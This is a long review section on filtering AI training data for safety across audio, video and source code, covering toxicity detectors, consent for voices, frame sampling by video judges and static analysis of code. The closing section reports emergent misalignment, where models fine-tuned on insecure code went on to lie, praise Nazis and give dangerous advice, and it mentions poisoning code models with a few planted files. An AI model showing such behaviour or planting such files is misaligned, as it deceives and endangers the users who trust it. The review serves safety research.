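A developer could try to restore the information missing from a transcript. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tested whether AI systems change a decision when the speaker's voice gives them a reason to. One pipeline transcribed the speech and passed the words to a text model. Giving it the audio instead of a transcript shifted its decisions by 0.01 on the study's scale, which is no detectable effect. Keeping hesitations and repetitions in the transcript didn't help. Adding labels for emotion and background sounds raised the shift to 0.06, but the margin of error extended to zero. Eleven systems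 that take audio directly responded to the voice more than the words-only pipeline did. The study didn't filter any training data, but a filter that uses transcripts would lack the same information.

### Judging the sound directly

Costa-jussà and colleagues tested whether a classifier detects toxic speech (insults, threats, hate and obscenity) better from the sound or from a transcript. People labelled 20,000 clips each in English and Spanish, and 4,000 in each of 28 other languages. The classifier could work with either input because it used SONAR, a model that converts speech and text into the same kind of numerical representation.

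The team fixed precision at 30% for most languages, so seven in ten flagged clips were harmless. At that setting, the classifier caught an average of 58% of toxic clips from transcripts and 48% from sound. Transcripts worked much better than sound in English (67% to 23%), but sound worked better in Dutch (84% to 52%) and Mandarin (35% to 16%). The team suggests that transcription quality may vary between languages.

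This comparison probably favours transcripts. The researchers ran text classifiers on transcripts to find enough toxic clips to label, so "see you tomorrow" said in a threatening tone had little chance of being selected. They acknowledge that their data may be biased towards toxic wording.

Luo and colleagues selected their clips in a similar way, but their data also show how often a transcript filter raises false alarms. They cut Mandarin recordings from the web into 770,000 clips and kept about 52,000, nearly all because a text classifier scored the transcript above 0.75 out of 1 for toxicity. Listeners judged only 32% of these clips to be toxic, so discarding everything above that threshold would remove about two harmless clips for every toxic one. Nobody listened to the other 718,000 clips, so the number of toxic clips the classifier missed is unknown.

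The team then trained detectors on different kinds of information from the labelled clips:

| What the detector used | Detection rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion in the voice | 41.1% | 0.48 |
| Sound (SONAR) | 50.3% | 0.54 |
| Transcript (SONAR) | 59.1% | 0.57 |
| Sound (XLS-R, a speech model) | 62.5% | 0.61 |
| Transcript and emotion | 70.1% | 0.62 |
| Transcript, emotion and sound (XLS-R) | 63.5% | 0.64 |

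Using emotion as well as the transcript caught 11 percentage points more of the toxic clips at about the same precision. The best detector by F1 still missed more than a third of the toxic clips and wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. That false positive rate should be lower on an ordinary corpus, because nearly all the harmless clips in this test had suspicious transcripts. Threats were an exception, since the transcript alone identified them best. The dataset has only about 560 clips with a threatening tone, but the result makes sense if many threats resemble the one about the family.

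*Beyond Content* (Ba, Yi and colleagues, 2026) collects cases that these datasets lack. Of its 32,561 English clips, about 61 hours in total, 6,728 are toxic only because of how the speaker delivers the words. The team asked several models whether the toxicity in a clip came from the words, the delivery or both. For delivery, Gemini-2.5-Flash had an F1 of 0.20 and GPT-4o Audio had 0.003, which means that GPT-4o Audio almost never correctly identified delivery as the source. ToxiAlert, a small detector that the team trained on the same dataset, scored 0.83.

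Synthetic speech may explain part of ToxiAlert's advantage. For 12,816 of the clips, GPT-4o wrote harmlessly worded sentences, and a speech generator converted them to speech using character voices that the team chose for their menacing or suggestive style. As with synthetic pictures, a detector could do well on such clips just by recognising the generator. ToxiAlert was less accurate on an older dataset by other researchers, which defines toxicity by wording alone. It caught 81% of the toxic clips there, but its balanced accuracy of 72.3% implies that it wrongly flagged about 36% of the harmless ones.

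The team's definition of toxicity also causes problems for curation. They consistently found clips with harmless words but toxic delivery only in the categories of sarcasm, horror and sexual content. A developer who removed all such clips would lose a lot of comedy and ghost stories, so a constitution would need rules for when a sarcastic or frightening voice is acceptable.

A judge that is given the audio may still not use the speaker's tone. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared four speech models with pipelines that transcribe the speech first, and found that some models behave more like these pipelines than others. Before using a speech model as a judge, a developer could have an actor say the same sentence kindly and cruelly, and check whether the score changes.

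### What is in the training sets

Agnew and colleagues identified 175 datasets in research papers on audio AI and audited nine large or popular ones in detail. A text classifier flagged about 1% to 3% of each as toxic, which amounted to hundreds of hours. Racist and homophobic words were especially common in three of the datasets, including LibriVox, a library of recordings by volunteers reading books that are often more than a century old.

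These percentages come from transcripts, so they don't capture toxicity in how the words are spoken. The researchers also excluded VoxPopuli, partly because only a small fraction of it has transcripts. Its 400,000 hours of European Parliament recordings make up about 70% of all the speech they counted.

The researchers also listened to samples and found problems that a toxicity score wouldn't detect. AudioSet, a collection of two million ten-second clips from YouTube, includes children talking to the camera. Many of its clips are over a decade old and come from videos with fewer than a thousand views. What the children say may be harmless, but they almost certainly never agreed to its use in training an AI model.

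### Voices and consent

A developer could remove every insult from a collection of audiobooks and still train a model that copies the narrators' voices. A fraudster could then use one of those voices to ask the narrator's family for money. This harm comes from the copied voice, so it can occur even if every sentence in the training data is harmless. Agnew and colleagues found the voiceprints of tens of thousands of people in the datasets they audited, sometimes with information that reveals the speakers' names. Barnett (2023) reviewed 884 papers on generative audio and found that fewer than 10% discussed any possible negative effects.

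A constitution could include the rule "no voices of people who have not agreed to this use", but a judge can't apply it by listening, because a recording sounds the same with or without consent. The developer needs a record of who is speaking and what they agreed to. A licence for the recording may not be enough. LibriVox allows almost any use of its recordings, but a volunteer who read a novel for it in 2006 is unlikely to have considered voice cloning.

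Speaker recognition could help a developer find and remove recordings of people who have objected to being included, but the developer would have to keep voiceprints of those people to do it.

Removing someone's recordings also doesn't prevent a model from imitating their voice. *MiMo-Audio* (2025) describes a Xiaomi speech model trained on more than 100 million hours of audio. Its developers gave it 16 pairs of recordings in which two people said the same sentences, then a new sentence from one of them. The model could repeat the new sentence in the other person's voice, although the developers report that its training data didn't include this task. A consent filter can therefore help keep private material out of the training data, but it doesn't stop a model from copying a voice from a sample.

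Copyright in music raises a similar problem, since a song can be harmless and still unlicensed. Copyright is easier to check than consent, because companies can compare a recording with a database of known music. *Stable Audio 3* (2026), a generator of music and sound effects, searched its Creative Commons recordings for any with at least 30 seconds of likely music, sent those to a content-detection company, and removed the copyrighted material the company found. *Stable Audio Open* (2024) did a similar check and removed mostly field recordings with copyrighted music in the background. A licence from the person who made the recording does not cover that music.

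Outsiders have limited ways to check what audio a developer used for training. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) found no reliable way to show that a model had trained on a particular recording. Combining the weak evidence from many recordings worked, even for fairly small collections, so a musician with several albums has a better chance of proving that a model trained on their work than someone with a single video online.

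### What developers say about filtering

The *MiMo-Audio* developers scored the content of speech from transcripts and used a separate model to describe the voice, emotion and background sounds in words. They then removed segments with too much noise, low quality or "unsafe content". The paper's data section doesn't define "unsafe" or report how much they removed. The sound descriptions could help with constitutional filtering, because a text judge could score them together with the transcript.

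Other developers describe very different practices. The *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (2026) reports removing recordings with speech, personal information or "other unsuitable content" from its sound-effect data. The *Qwen-Audio-VAE Technical Report* (2026) lists checks for missing files, wrong durations, corrupted audio and content quality. The *JavisDiT++* paper (2026), which describes a model that generates video with sound, reports applying no filter to its 780,000 pairs of audio and text so that the model would produce as wide a range of sounds as possible. The sources of these pairs include AudioSet, the collection with the children's videos.

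These statements are too vague for anyone to repeat the safety filtering or estimate its detection rate. For example, "unsuitable" could describe a clip that contains a scream, a slur or an unwanted noise, such as a dog barking over rain.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained audio models with and without a safety filter and compared the results. The closest is *Raon-OpenTTS* (2026), which compared speech generators trained on data that had passed different quality filters. Removing the worst 15% of the data generally worked better than removing 50%. The filters screened for problems such as noise or mismatches between text and speech, so the result doesn't show what a safety filter would do.

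A suitable experiment would train at least four versions of the same model: one on all the recordings, one on only those that passed a transcript filter, one on only those that also passed a filter for sound, and one with the same number of hours removed at random, to control for the amount of data. As with the image generators, each version would need several training runs to allow for chance.

All versions should also start from the same text model. MiMo-Audio began as a text model and was then trained on both text and audio, so filtering only its recordings would not have removed any dangerous knowledge it had learned from text.

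Researchers could test knowledge and refusals with the method from *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026), which presents each unsafe request in both text and speech. It counts only the requests that the model understood, so that a failure to understand isn't mistaken for a refusal. Researchers should repeat the tests after fine-tuning, since *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on even harmless recordings can weaken a model's safety training.

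That method uses a uniform synthetic voice to keep tone out of the test. To measure delivery, researchers could have each model read neutral sentences aloud and ask listeners to rate how threatening or contemptuous it sounds, without telling them which model they are hearing. A transcript filter should make the model less likely to produce insults, but it would probably do little to stop the model from saying "see you tomorrow" in a threatening tone.

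## What changes for video?

A video filter has to deal with the problems of both pictures and sound, and also with time. A ten-minute video at 24 frames per second contains 14,400 pictures, and their meaning may depend on their order. To keep the work manageable, developers cut videos into short clips and judge a few frames from each. Both shortcuts affect which harms a filter can find.

### From raw videos to training clips

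*World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) describes how NVIDIA curated training data for Cosmos-Predict2.5, a video generator for developing robots and self-driving cars. The company started with more than 200 million videos, totaling about 35 million hours. A program split them at the cuts between shots, which produced over 6 billion clips of 5 to 60 seconds. Filters then removed clips with poor composition, unsuitable motion, too much on-screen text or visible distortion. The last filter was a vision-language model, because it needs the most computation. About 4% of the clips passed all the filters. Another model captioned each five-second stretch, and a final step removed near-duplicates.

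Nearly all of this filtering is for quality. The paper also mentions removing "content that is unsuitable for training" but doesn't define it, and the subjects it names for exclusion are those that don't follow real physics, such as cartoons and video games. A pipeline that rejects 96% of its clips can therefore still keep a video of an assault if it is sharp and well lit.

Each step can affect safety even if the developer added it for another reason:

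| Step | What it does for quality | What it means for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Split into shots | Avoids sudden cuts within a clip | May separate an act from its context |
| Sample frames | Saves computation | Limits which events the judge can detect |
| Caption | Teaches the generator to follow prompts | Produces text that a constitution can be applied to |
| Score and remove | Discards blurred or static clips | Discards harmful clips, if a judge looks for them |
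| Deduplicate | Reduces repetition | Lets one decision cover every copy |

Some developers describe separate safety filters. *Wan* (2025), on a family of open-weight video generators, reports scoring all training data with an internal "not safe for work" model. ByteDance's *Seedance 1.0* (2025) lists classifiers for pornography, explicit violence, child exploitation and explicit nudity. *Visko Orbis 1.0* (2026), on a generator of long interactive videos, has a broader list that includes self-harm, extremism, dangerous or illegal activity and sensitive personal information. Its developers make exceptions for documentary, educational, scientific and medical material where appropriate, and hold unclear cases for further review. This is close to a constitution, but the data section leaves out the rules themselves, the number of clips removed and the filter's error rates, as does Seedance's. Other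 developers report less. The filtering section of *Hy-Nomas* (2026), on interactive world generation, names only filters for quality and format.

The order of the steps also matters. Seedance crops out subtitles and on-screen graphics before its safety filter runs, which could remove a warning that a stunt is dangerous. It also removes near-duplicates after the filter, which gives a harmful clip with several copies more chances to get through. Suppose a corpus has four copies of such a clip, and the filter catches each independently with 90% probability. The chance that at least one gets through is 34% (1 − 0.9⁴), compared with 10% for a single copy. Visko Orbis avoids this problem by merging near-duplicates before filtering. A developer could also remove or review the whole group whenever the filter flags one copy.

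### How many frames should a judge look at?

Suppose a judge receives eight evenly spaced frames from a ten-minute video. The frames are 75 seconds apart (600 / 8). If a harmful event lasts two seconds and could happen at any point, the chance that a sampled frame shows it is

2 / 75 ≈ 2.7%

Even a perfect image judge would miss the event about 97% of the time. To be sure of including it, the developer would need a frame at least every two seconds, or about 300 frames.

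Captions have the same weakness. *Seaweed-7B* (2025) describes a captioning model that receives 32 evenly spaced frames from each video. If something happens between two of these frames, the caption is unlikely to mention it.

Cutting the video into clips before sampling helps catch short events. Eight frames from a 12-second clip are 1.5 seconds apart, so at least one must fall within a two-second event. But the ten-minute video yields 50 clips, so the judge has to process 400 frames.

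In *SafeWatch*, Chen, Pinto and colleagues (2024) tried to choose frames more efficiently. (They are a different team from the one behind Anthropic's text experiment.) They trained a small network to divide a video into events that might be unsafe, then took one frame from each. A brief fight in a long video can get its own frame if the network recognises it as a separate event. One frame per event may still be too few to show how someone carries out a procedure.

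Looking at more frames also creates more chances for a false alarm. Suppose a judge checks 60 frames from a harmless clip, wrongly flags each with a probability of 0.1%, and removes the clip if it flags even one. If the errors are independent, the share of harmless clips removed is

1 − 0.999⁶⁰ ≈ 5.8%

A developer can reduce this by requiring more flagged frames, but will then miss more short events. *VBench++* (2024), a benchmark for video generators, calls a video unsafe only if more than half of its frames are flagged. The table compares three rules for a one-minute clip sampled at one frame per second, assuming that a harmful event appears in two frames and that the judge has an 80% chance of catching each one.

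| Flagged frames needed to remove the clip | Harmless clips removed | Two-second events caught |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 5.8% | 96% |
| At least two | 0.17% | 64% |
| More than half | Almost none | Almost none |

Requiring two flags looks like a good compromise only because the calculation treats errors as independent. Neighbouring frames usually look alike, so a judge that mistakes a red blanket for blood in one frame will probably do so in the next. If the 60 frames came in 30 nearly identical pairs that always got the same verdict, the one-flag rule would remove 3.0% of harmless clips instead of 5.8%. The two-flag rule would also remove 3.0%, instead of 0.17%, because false flags would come in pairs. Both rules would catch 80% of the events. A developer therefore has to measure error rates on whole clips, since the single-frame rate doesn't determine them.

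How readily a developer should remove clips depends on the harm. For sexual images of children, one flagged frame should be enough to remove a clip. For a category such as fighting, where false alarms could remove a lot of sport and film from the corpus, the developer could send flagged clips to a slower judge before deleting anything.

### Harms that no single frame shows

Some harms depend on the order of events. A video might show a man stirring powder into a glass and a woman drinking from it. He may be drugging her if he stirs first, but if she drinks and leaves before he stirs, he may be taking a headache remedy. The two versions can contain the same frames, so any rule that scores frames separately and counts the flags will treat them alike.

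Videos that demonstrate a procedure cause a similar problem. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a step-by-step tutorial on assembling a dangerous device. A single frame of someone soldering a wire or weighing a powder could come from an ordinary workshop or kitchen.

Sound can also change what the pictures mean. Footage of commuters leaving a station is ordinary until a voice explains when the crowd is largest and where the guards stand. A transcript would reveal this, but it wouldn't reveal a cheerful song played over a beating to mock the victim. The soundtrack matters more for a model that generates video and sound together than for one that learns only from pictures and captions, which can't learn from the song.

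Cutting a video into clips hides many of these harms from the judge. If a developer cuts a five-minute bomb tutorial into 25 clips of 12 seconds, most of them may look harmless, and a judge that evaluates each clip separately will keep them. The generator also receives only these clips, so it has less chance to learn the procedure. But a single clip may still show the crucial step, and a caption may name the device.

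Safety filtering of individual clips also becomes less effective when developers merge the clips. Seaweed-7B merges single-shot clips into longer sequences to learn long videos, and Visko Orbis keeps neighbouring shots together when they form one event, in clips of up to four minutes. These longer clips can contain a whole procedure. If the safety filter runs before the merging, no judge checks the merged clip that the model trains on.

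Short clips can also make harmless material look harmful. A few seconds of a massacre may come from a documentary whose narrator speaks only before and after them. Visko Orbis's exception for documentaries is hard to apply unless the judge knows where the clip came from. One solution is to judge the original video before cutting it and attach the verdict and a short summary to every clip. A second check of each clip would still be useful, since the judge can miss a brief violation in a long video.

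### Judges for whole videos

SafeWatch is a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, designed to apply written policies to video. Its input is the sampled frames and a set of policies, and its output lists the policies the video violates, with an explanation. Long lists of policies can bias such models towards those in particular positions, so SafeWatch processes each policy separately. It also discards most of the visual information that seems irrelevant to the policies, which saves computation.

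Chen and colleagues built a dataset of 2 million real and generated videos in six categories: sexual content, abuse, violence, misinformation, illegal activity and extremism. Several models generated the labels through simulated debate, and people checked samples. On real videos, the team's model, SafeWatch, averaged 72.6% accuracy and took 3.9 seconds per video, compared with 43.4% and 6.3 seconds for GPT-4o. It also outperformed GPT-4o on three categories absent from its training: child safety, firearms and road accidents.

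SafeWatch's accuracy fell by eight points, to 64.7%, when the team reordered and reworded the policies, and was 64.5% when they declared one subcategory safe. The drop after rewording shows that the filter doesn't apply the rules consistently.

In *SafeLens*, Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) found several wrong labels in a random sample of the SafeWatch data. They measured whether training on each example would help the model classify a separate set of videos, and used this to select 48,000 examples to keep. In their judge, a small classifier first uses the internal activity of a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model to sort the video into one of seven classes, the six harms or "safe". If the classifier's confidence is below 90%, the vision-language model receives captions of the frames and reasons in writing before it decides.

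They tested SafeLens and other judges on generated videos from the SafeWatch dataset:

| Judge | Average accuracy over seven classes | Safe videos classed as safe |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLens, both stages | 76.7% | 79.5% |
| SafeLens, fast stage only | 73.1% | 87.6% |
| SafeWatch-8B | 59.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.9% | 88.5% |

SafeWatch's own paper reports 72.0% on generated videos, but it mixes harmless examples into each harm category instead of counting them as a separate class, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

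The last column matters more for filtering a corpus than the average suggests, because safe videos count for one seventh of the average but make up most of a normal corpus. SafeLens would remove about 20% of the safe test videos, compared with 9% for SafeWatch. The slower reasoning stage raises average accuracy by 3.6 points but also raises the false positive rate from about 12% to 20%. Average accuracy also falls when a judge confuses two kinds of harm, which makes no difference if the developer removes both. A developer choosing between these judges would need to know how often each one labels harmful videos as safe.

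SafeLens takes an average of 1.76 seconds per video on a B200, a recent NVIDIA processor. At that speed, one processor would need about 335 years for Cosmos's 6 billion clips, but 11 years for the 200 million that passed its filters. This is a good reason to run a slow model late in the filtering process, although illegal material should be removed as early as possible.

Other recent judges can also use sound. *OmniGuard* (2025) applies written guidelines to any combination of text, images, video and audio, and explains its decision. Zhu and colleagues trained GuardReasoner-Omni on 181,000 examples of these four kinds of data. Its 7-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 0.96 on XD-Violence, a set of violent videos, but 0.69 on FVC, a set of misleading ones. The training data included examples from XD-Violence but not FVC, which may explain part of the difference. Its F1 was only 0.45 on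 the toxic speech clips of MuTox.

A judge might score well on violent videos without understanding sequences, since one frame of a fight may be enough for the right verdict. A more direct test would be to shuffle the frames of the powder video, or replace the soundtrack of the station footage, and check whether the verdict changes as it should.

### Does filtering make a video generator safer?

OpenAI says little about how it filtered the training data for Sora 2, its model for generating video with sound. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) refers to "rigorous filtering" for quality and risk, and to sourcing datasets responsibly so that they exclude child sexual abuse material. It doesn't list the filter's categories or report how much data the filter removed.

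The card's accuracy figures are for the filters that check finished videos by scanning frames, captions and audio transcripts. In tests with thousands of adversarial prompts, these filters blocked 95.1% (violence and gore) to 99.7% (self-harm) of unsafe videos and let through 94.6% to 99.1% of harmless ones, depending on the category. OpenAI generated the test videos with a "helpful-only" version of the model. That version could evidently still produce unsafe videos, so filtering the training data had not removed the ability.

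No published experiment seems to compare how often the same video generator produces harmful videos when trained on filtered versus unfiltered data. The SafeWatch and SafeLens results measure only how well a judge labels videos.

Evidence from actual use is hard to interpret. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) counted models and videos on several websites and found that people used some open-weight generators, including Wan 2.x, disproportionately for sexual content. Wan's developers had filtered such content from their training data, but this didn't prevent the use. The study couldn't show how much worse an unfiltered Wan would have been. Many of the models it counted were specialised variants, and users may have fine-tuned them to restore what the filter had removed.

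A controlled experiment could follow the design suggested earlier for audio, training one generator on unfiltered clips, a second on clips filtered frame by frame, and a third on clips whose original videos had passed a judge. Researchers should prompt each generator for complete procedures as well as single violent or sexual scenes, because a frame filter could reduce such scenes without affecting the procedures. Many video generators, including Seedance, also train on still images, so the researchers would have to filter those too.

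## What should a filter for source code look for?

Source code is text, so a developer can score it with an ordinary text filter, without captions or transcripts. The scores may still be wrong, because such filters learn what harm looks like mostly from prose. Programmers use violent words for harmless operations, such as killing child processes, executing commands and injecting dependencies. But a function that gives a thief access to a bank's database may contain only words like "user", "query" and "return".

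Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found source code, safety data sheets and domain ownership records among the typical false alarms of a text classifier. They used a classifier from Maini and colleagues to score a large pretraining corpus from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe), then had Claude Opus 4.6 rate samples of the flagged documents again. Of 975 documents with a score of 5, Claude confirmed 2.7% as severe and rated 61% benign. The team could tolerate these errors because its method adds a short comment to each flagged document, in the voice of the future assistant. A needless comment does little damage, whereas a filter would have deleted the harmless code.

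The audit doesn't give an error rate for code alone. It also covered only documents that scored 3 or more, so it can't show how much harmful code the classifier let through.

### Five kinds of unwanted code

A source code filter needs a different detector for each kind of problem, so "harmful" is too vague a label. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of quality problems in code models, distinguishes security flaws in training code from problems with licences, origin and sensitive content. Malware and deliberately planted files also need their own detectors.

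| Target | Usual detector | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable code: honest programs with flaws that attackers can exploit | Static analysis, which checks code against rules without running it | Flaws that no rule covers, or that depend on the rest of the program |
| Malware: programs written to do damage | A malware scanner, which compares files with known malicious ones | New or disguised malware, and the intentions of whoever uses a dual-use tool |
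| Secrets and personal data: passwords, access keys, addresses | Pattern matching for strings with a typical form | A password that is an ordinary word, or whether a key is real or a placeholder |
| Code used against its licence | The project's licence record | Files copied from a project with a different licence |
| Planted examples: files meant to corrupt a model | Static analysis and checks on where files came from | Files that look like ordinary code from an ordinary project |

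These filters serve the three aims from the first section. Removing malware targets a capability, removing vulnerable code targets a disposition, and removing secrets and unlicensed code is meant to keep the material itself out of the training data.

A developer can filter code by licence simply by consulting a record, but programmers often copy files between projects, and the record may describe the copy rather than the original. *Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) checked The Stack v2, a public collection of code for training models, against a database that covers the version histories of nearly all public projects. The smaller, cleaned edition of The Stack has 87 million files, of which 9.8 million appeared in more than one project. For 62% of these, The Stack listed a different project from the one where the file first appeared. About 286,000 of the misattributed files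 came from projects with restrictive licences, although The Stack listed them as permissively licensed or as having no licence.

Planted examples are hard to defend against because an attacker needs so few. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes research in which a handful of crafted files made a code-completion model suggest insecure code, and the attacker could aim the effect at a particular project. If a handful is enough, a filter that catches 90% of planted files offers little protection, because the attacker can plant ten times as many.

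### What code offers that prose does not

Code follows a strict grammar, so a program can parse it reliably. Bandit, a static analyser for Python, turns each file into a tree of its grammatical parts. Unlike a word filter, it can therefore distinguish a call to eval, a function that runs text as code, from the word "eval" in a message to the user.

A developer can also run code and test it, which isn't possible with a newspaper article. For example, they can type a database command into a login form to see whether the program executes it. But running unknown code requires an isolated computer and whatever libraries the code depends on, which is hard to arrange for millions of files. The tests that come with a project mostly check that it works as intended, so a vulnerable program can pass them all.

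Even a perfect analysis of a function may not show whether it is safe, because that can depend on the code that calls it. Suppose a function passes text to the operating system as a command. It is harmless if the program only gives it the word "date", but if the program gives it whatever a visitor types into a web page, the visitor can delete the server's files. Judging the whole project would help, as the section on units suggested, but a function in a public library has callers in projects the developer has never seen.

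*Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the seriousness of a flaw depends on how a function is used. The analyser Semgrep flagged a function that used the MD5 method to create a short code from a vehicle's listing number, because attackers can construct two inputs with the same MD5 code. That flaw is serious in a digital signature but probably doesn't matter in a column of labels for second-hand cars.

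The choice of rules also strongly affects how much code a filter removes. Semgrep flagged about 5% of the Python functions that Improta and colleagues examined. They contrast this with earlier work in which another analyser, PyLint, flagged between 39% and 97% of the functions in three datasets, often for poor indentation or overlong lines. Removing everything PyLint flagged would discard much of the corpus for reasons unrelated to security.

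### Does removing vulnerable code lead to safer code?

Models reproduce common mistakes. *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) studied a flawed way of serving files, widespread on GitHub, that lets an attacker read files outside the intended folder. When the researchers asked popular chatbots for a file-serving program, 76 of 80 results had the flaw if the prompt didn't mention security, and 56 of 80 had it even if the prompt asked for secure code. *Broken by Default* (2026) suggests that memory errors may recur in generated C programs because most C code on the internet lacks the necessary check. Both findings are consistent with models learning flaws from their training data, but testing that explanation requires comparing models trained on different data.

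Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, made such a comparison on a small scale. They ran Bandit on 113,811 Python functions from CodeSearchNet, a public collection of functions with descriptions, and it flagged 6,965 of them, about 6%. They then fine-tuned two copies of CodeT5, an existing code model, one on all the functions and the other on only those Bandit had not flagged.

Both models received five prompts for tasks where programmers often make security mistakes. On three, neither model wrote anything coherent enough to judge. When asked to run a shell command, the model trained on everything repeated a pointless check dozens of times. On a fourth prompt, about loading data from a file, both models chose a safe method.

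The two models' results differed only on the remaining prompt, which asked for a function that checks whether a user exists in a database. The model trained on everything wrote code that pasted the username into the database command, which lets an attacker type a command in place of a name. The model trained on the filtered functions used placeholders, the standard protection. However, its code needed corrections before it could run, and even with the paper's corrections to the query, it would report that a user exists whenever the query ran without an error.

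Xia and Alalfi call their evidence weak. It consists of one difference on one prompt between two training runs, and running each prompt three times added nothing because the repeats gave identical answers. Both models also started from a version of CodeT5 that had already been trained on code not filtered for this experiment.

Improta and colleagues ran a much larger test, with a training set of 4.4 million Python functions, each paired with a description. They removed the 219,723 functions that Semgrep flagged and another 37,253 with syntax errors, then fine-tuned the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder separately on the full and cleaned sets. Each version generated 551,641 functions from the same descriptions.

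| Result | Trained on everything | Trained on the cleaned set |
|---|---|---|
| Functions flagged by Semgrep | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Functions with syntax errors | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| Problems solved on HumanEval, a programming test | 51% | 50% |
| All warnings per 1,000 functions | 133 | 41 |
| Security warnings per 1,000 functions | 9.1 | 5.0 |

The last two rows are calculated from the totals and percentages in the paper. Cleaning reduced flagged code by well over half with no significant loss of programming ability. But most of the warnings concern untidy or fragile code, such as a useless condition or a file opened without naming its text encoding. Security warnings fell by about 45%, compared with 71% for all the others, so the paper's headline result overstates the effect on security.

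The syntax errors show a limit of filtering. Less than 1% of the training functions had such errors, but 7% of the functions the model wrote did. Removing every example that Semgrep found lowered the rate by less than half a percentage point. A model evidently makes many mistakes that it didn't copy from its training data, and filtering the data can't remove those.

Improta and colleagues used the same tool, Semgrep, to clean the training set and to grade the results. Some of the image experiments also used one tool for both jobs. Improta and colleagues checked 400 of Semgrep's warnings by hand and agreed with 97.75% of them, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the improvement, but they did not measure how many flaws it missed. Checking the results with a second analyser that has different rules, or attacking a sample of the generated functions, would be a better test.

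DeepSeek-Coder, like the model in Xia and Alalfi's experiment, had already been pretrained, in its case on 2 trillion tokens, mostly code. Semgrep flagged 7.09% of the functions it wrote before fine-tuning on cleaned code and 2.16% afterward. That is encouraging for a developer who lacks the resources to filter a whole pretraining corpus, but it doesn't show what filtering the pretraining code would add.

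### Replacing flawed code

Developers of code models already filter for quality. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, reports that OpenCoder's developers applied more than 130 filtering rules for particular programming languages. They also found that keeping only projects popular on GitHub reduced the variety of the data and made the model worse. According to the review, few studies of curation measure how readable or maintainable the resulting model's code is.

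Flawed code can be repaired instead of deleted, and programmers have often done the repair already. Public projects keep every earlier version of their files, with notes explaining each change. Jahanshahi and Mockus used this history to detect flawed code. If someone later changed a file and the note contains a word like "bug" or "fix", the older version probably had a fault. If the note cites an entry in CVE, the public list of known vulnerabilities, the fault was probably a security flaw.

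In the cleaned edition of The Stack v2, about 10% of files had a newer version, and about 14% of those newer versions looked like bug fixes. For 19,944 files, the commit message for the later change cited a CVE entry, with 6,947 different entries in all. Half of the updates to files in The Stack dated from before mid-2020, and the dataset was released in 2024, so its developers could have included those newer versions.

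This method can find flaws that no static rule covers, because a person who understood the program has already found them. It misses every flaw that nobody has noticed or mentioned. It also picks up some harmless files, since a change that fixes a vulnerability often touches files such as tests and instructions. When Jahanshahi and Mockus checked 20 of the supposed bug fixes, three were not clearly fixes. They propose replacing old files with newer versions but did not train a model to see whether this helps.

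Language models can do the rewriting when no repaired version exists. SwallowCode, another project covered in *Beyond Passing Tests*, first filtered code with PyLint and then had a language model rewrite it in a consistent style. But making code's style consistent can leave it just as vulnerable. In *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) targeted security directly. They had a language model repair real vulnerabilities, built a dataset from the pairs of flawed and repaired code, and trained models with a method that rewards the tokens that make code secure. The models wrote code with substantially fewer vulnerabilities. Since the team changed both the data and the training method, this result doesn't show how much the repairs alone contributed.

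Repair suits code better than it suited the biothreat papers that O'Brien and colleagues rewrote with false facts. A repaired function stays useful, and a developer can run it before and after the repair to check that it still does its job. The developer also needs to test inputs that an attacker might try, because the flawed version worked on ordinary inputs too.

### When insecure code changes more than the code

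Training on vulnerable code can also cause harm outside programming. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 conversations in which a user asks for help with a Python task and the assistant returns insecure code that the user didn't request, without a warning. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in answer to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends the experiment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) gives the reported rates as roughly 20% of responses for GPT-4o and 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

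The flaws can be very small. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) gives an example in which the assistant completes a program that should fetch data only from a company's own web addresses. The assistant's search pattern for the permitted addresses has an unescaped full stop before "mycompany.com". An unescaped full stop matches any character, so the program would also accept "evil-mycompany.com", which anyone could register. Bandit or Semgrep would probably flag this function for setting no time limit on the request, but they would catch the loose pattern only if someone had written a rule for it.

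Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code and on insecure code requested for an educational purpose, such as a lesson. Neither set caused the broad misbehaviour. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also reports this result for the educational code. The educational set contained the same kind of flaws as the insecure code that did cause misbehaviour, so the code alone can't explain the difference. A likely explanation is that the model learns what sort of assistant would give such an answer, and sabotaging a trusting user suggests a malicious assistant in a way that helping a teacher doesn't.

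The label therefore depends on the context as well as the code, much as a meme's label depends on its picture as well as its text. A filter that scores only the code would score both sets the same, although one did far more damage than the other. Xia and Alalfi stripped comments from the code before training, as did Improta and colleagues. That was reasonable for their purposes, but here it would remove the comment "vulnerable on purpose, do not use".

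Stating an innocent purpose in the training data doesn't fully protect a model from learning to misbehave. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational data misbehaved when a test question said that the task was for educational purposes. The original tests missed this because their questions didn't resemble the training data. A developer who keeps insecure code because its context looks innocent should therefore test the model in that context too.

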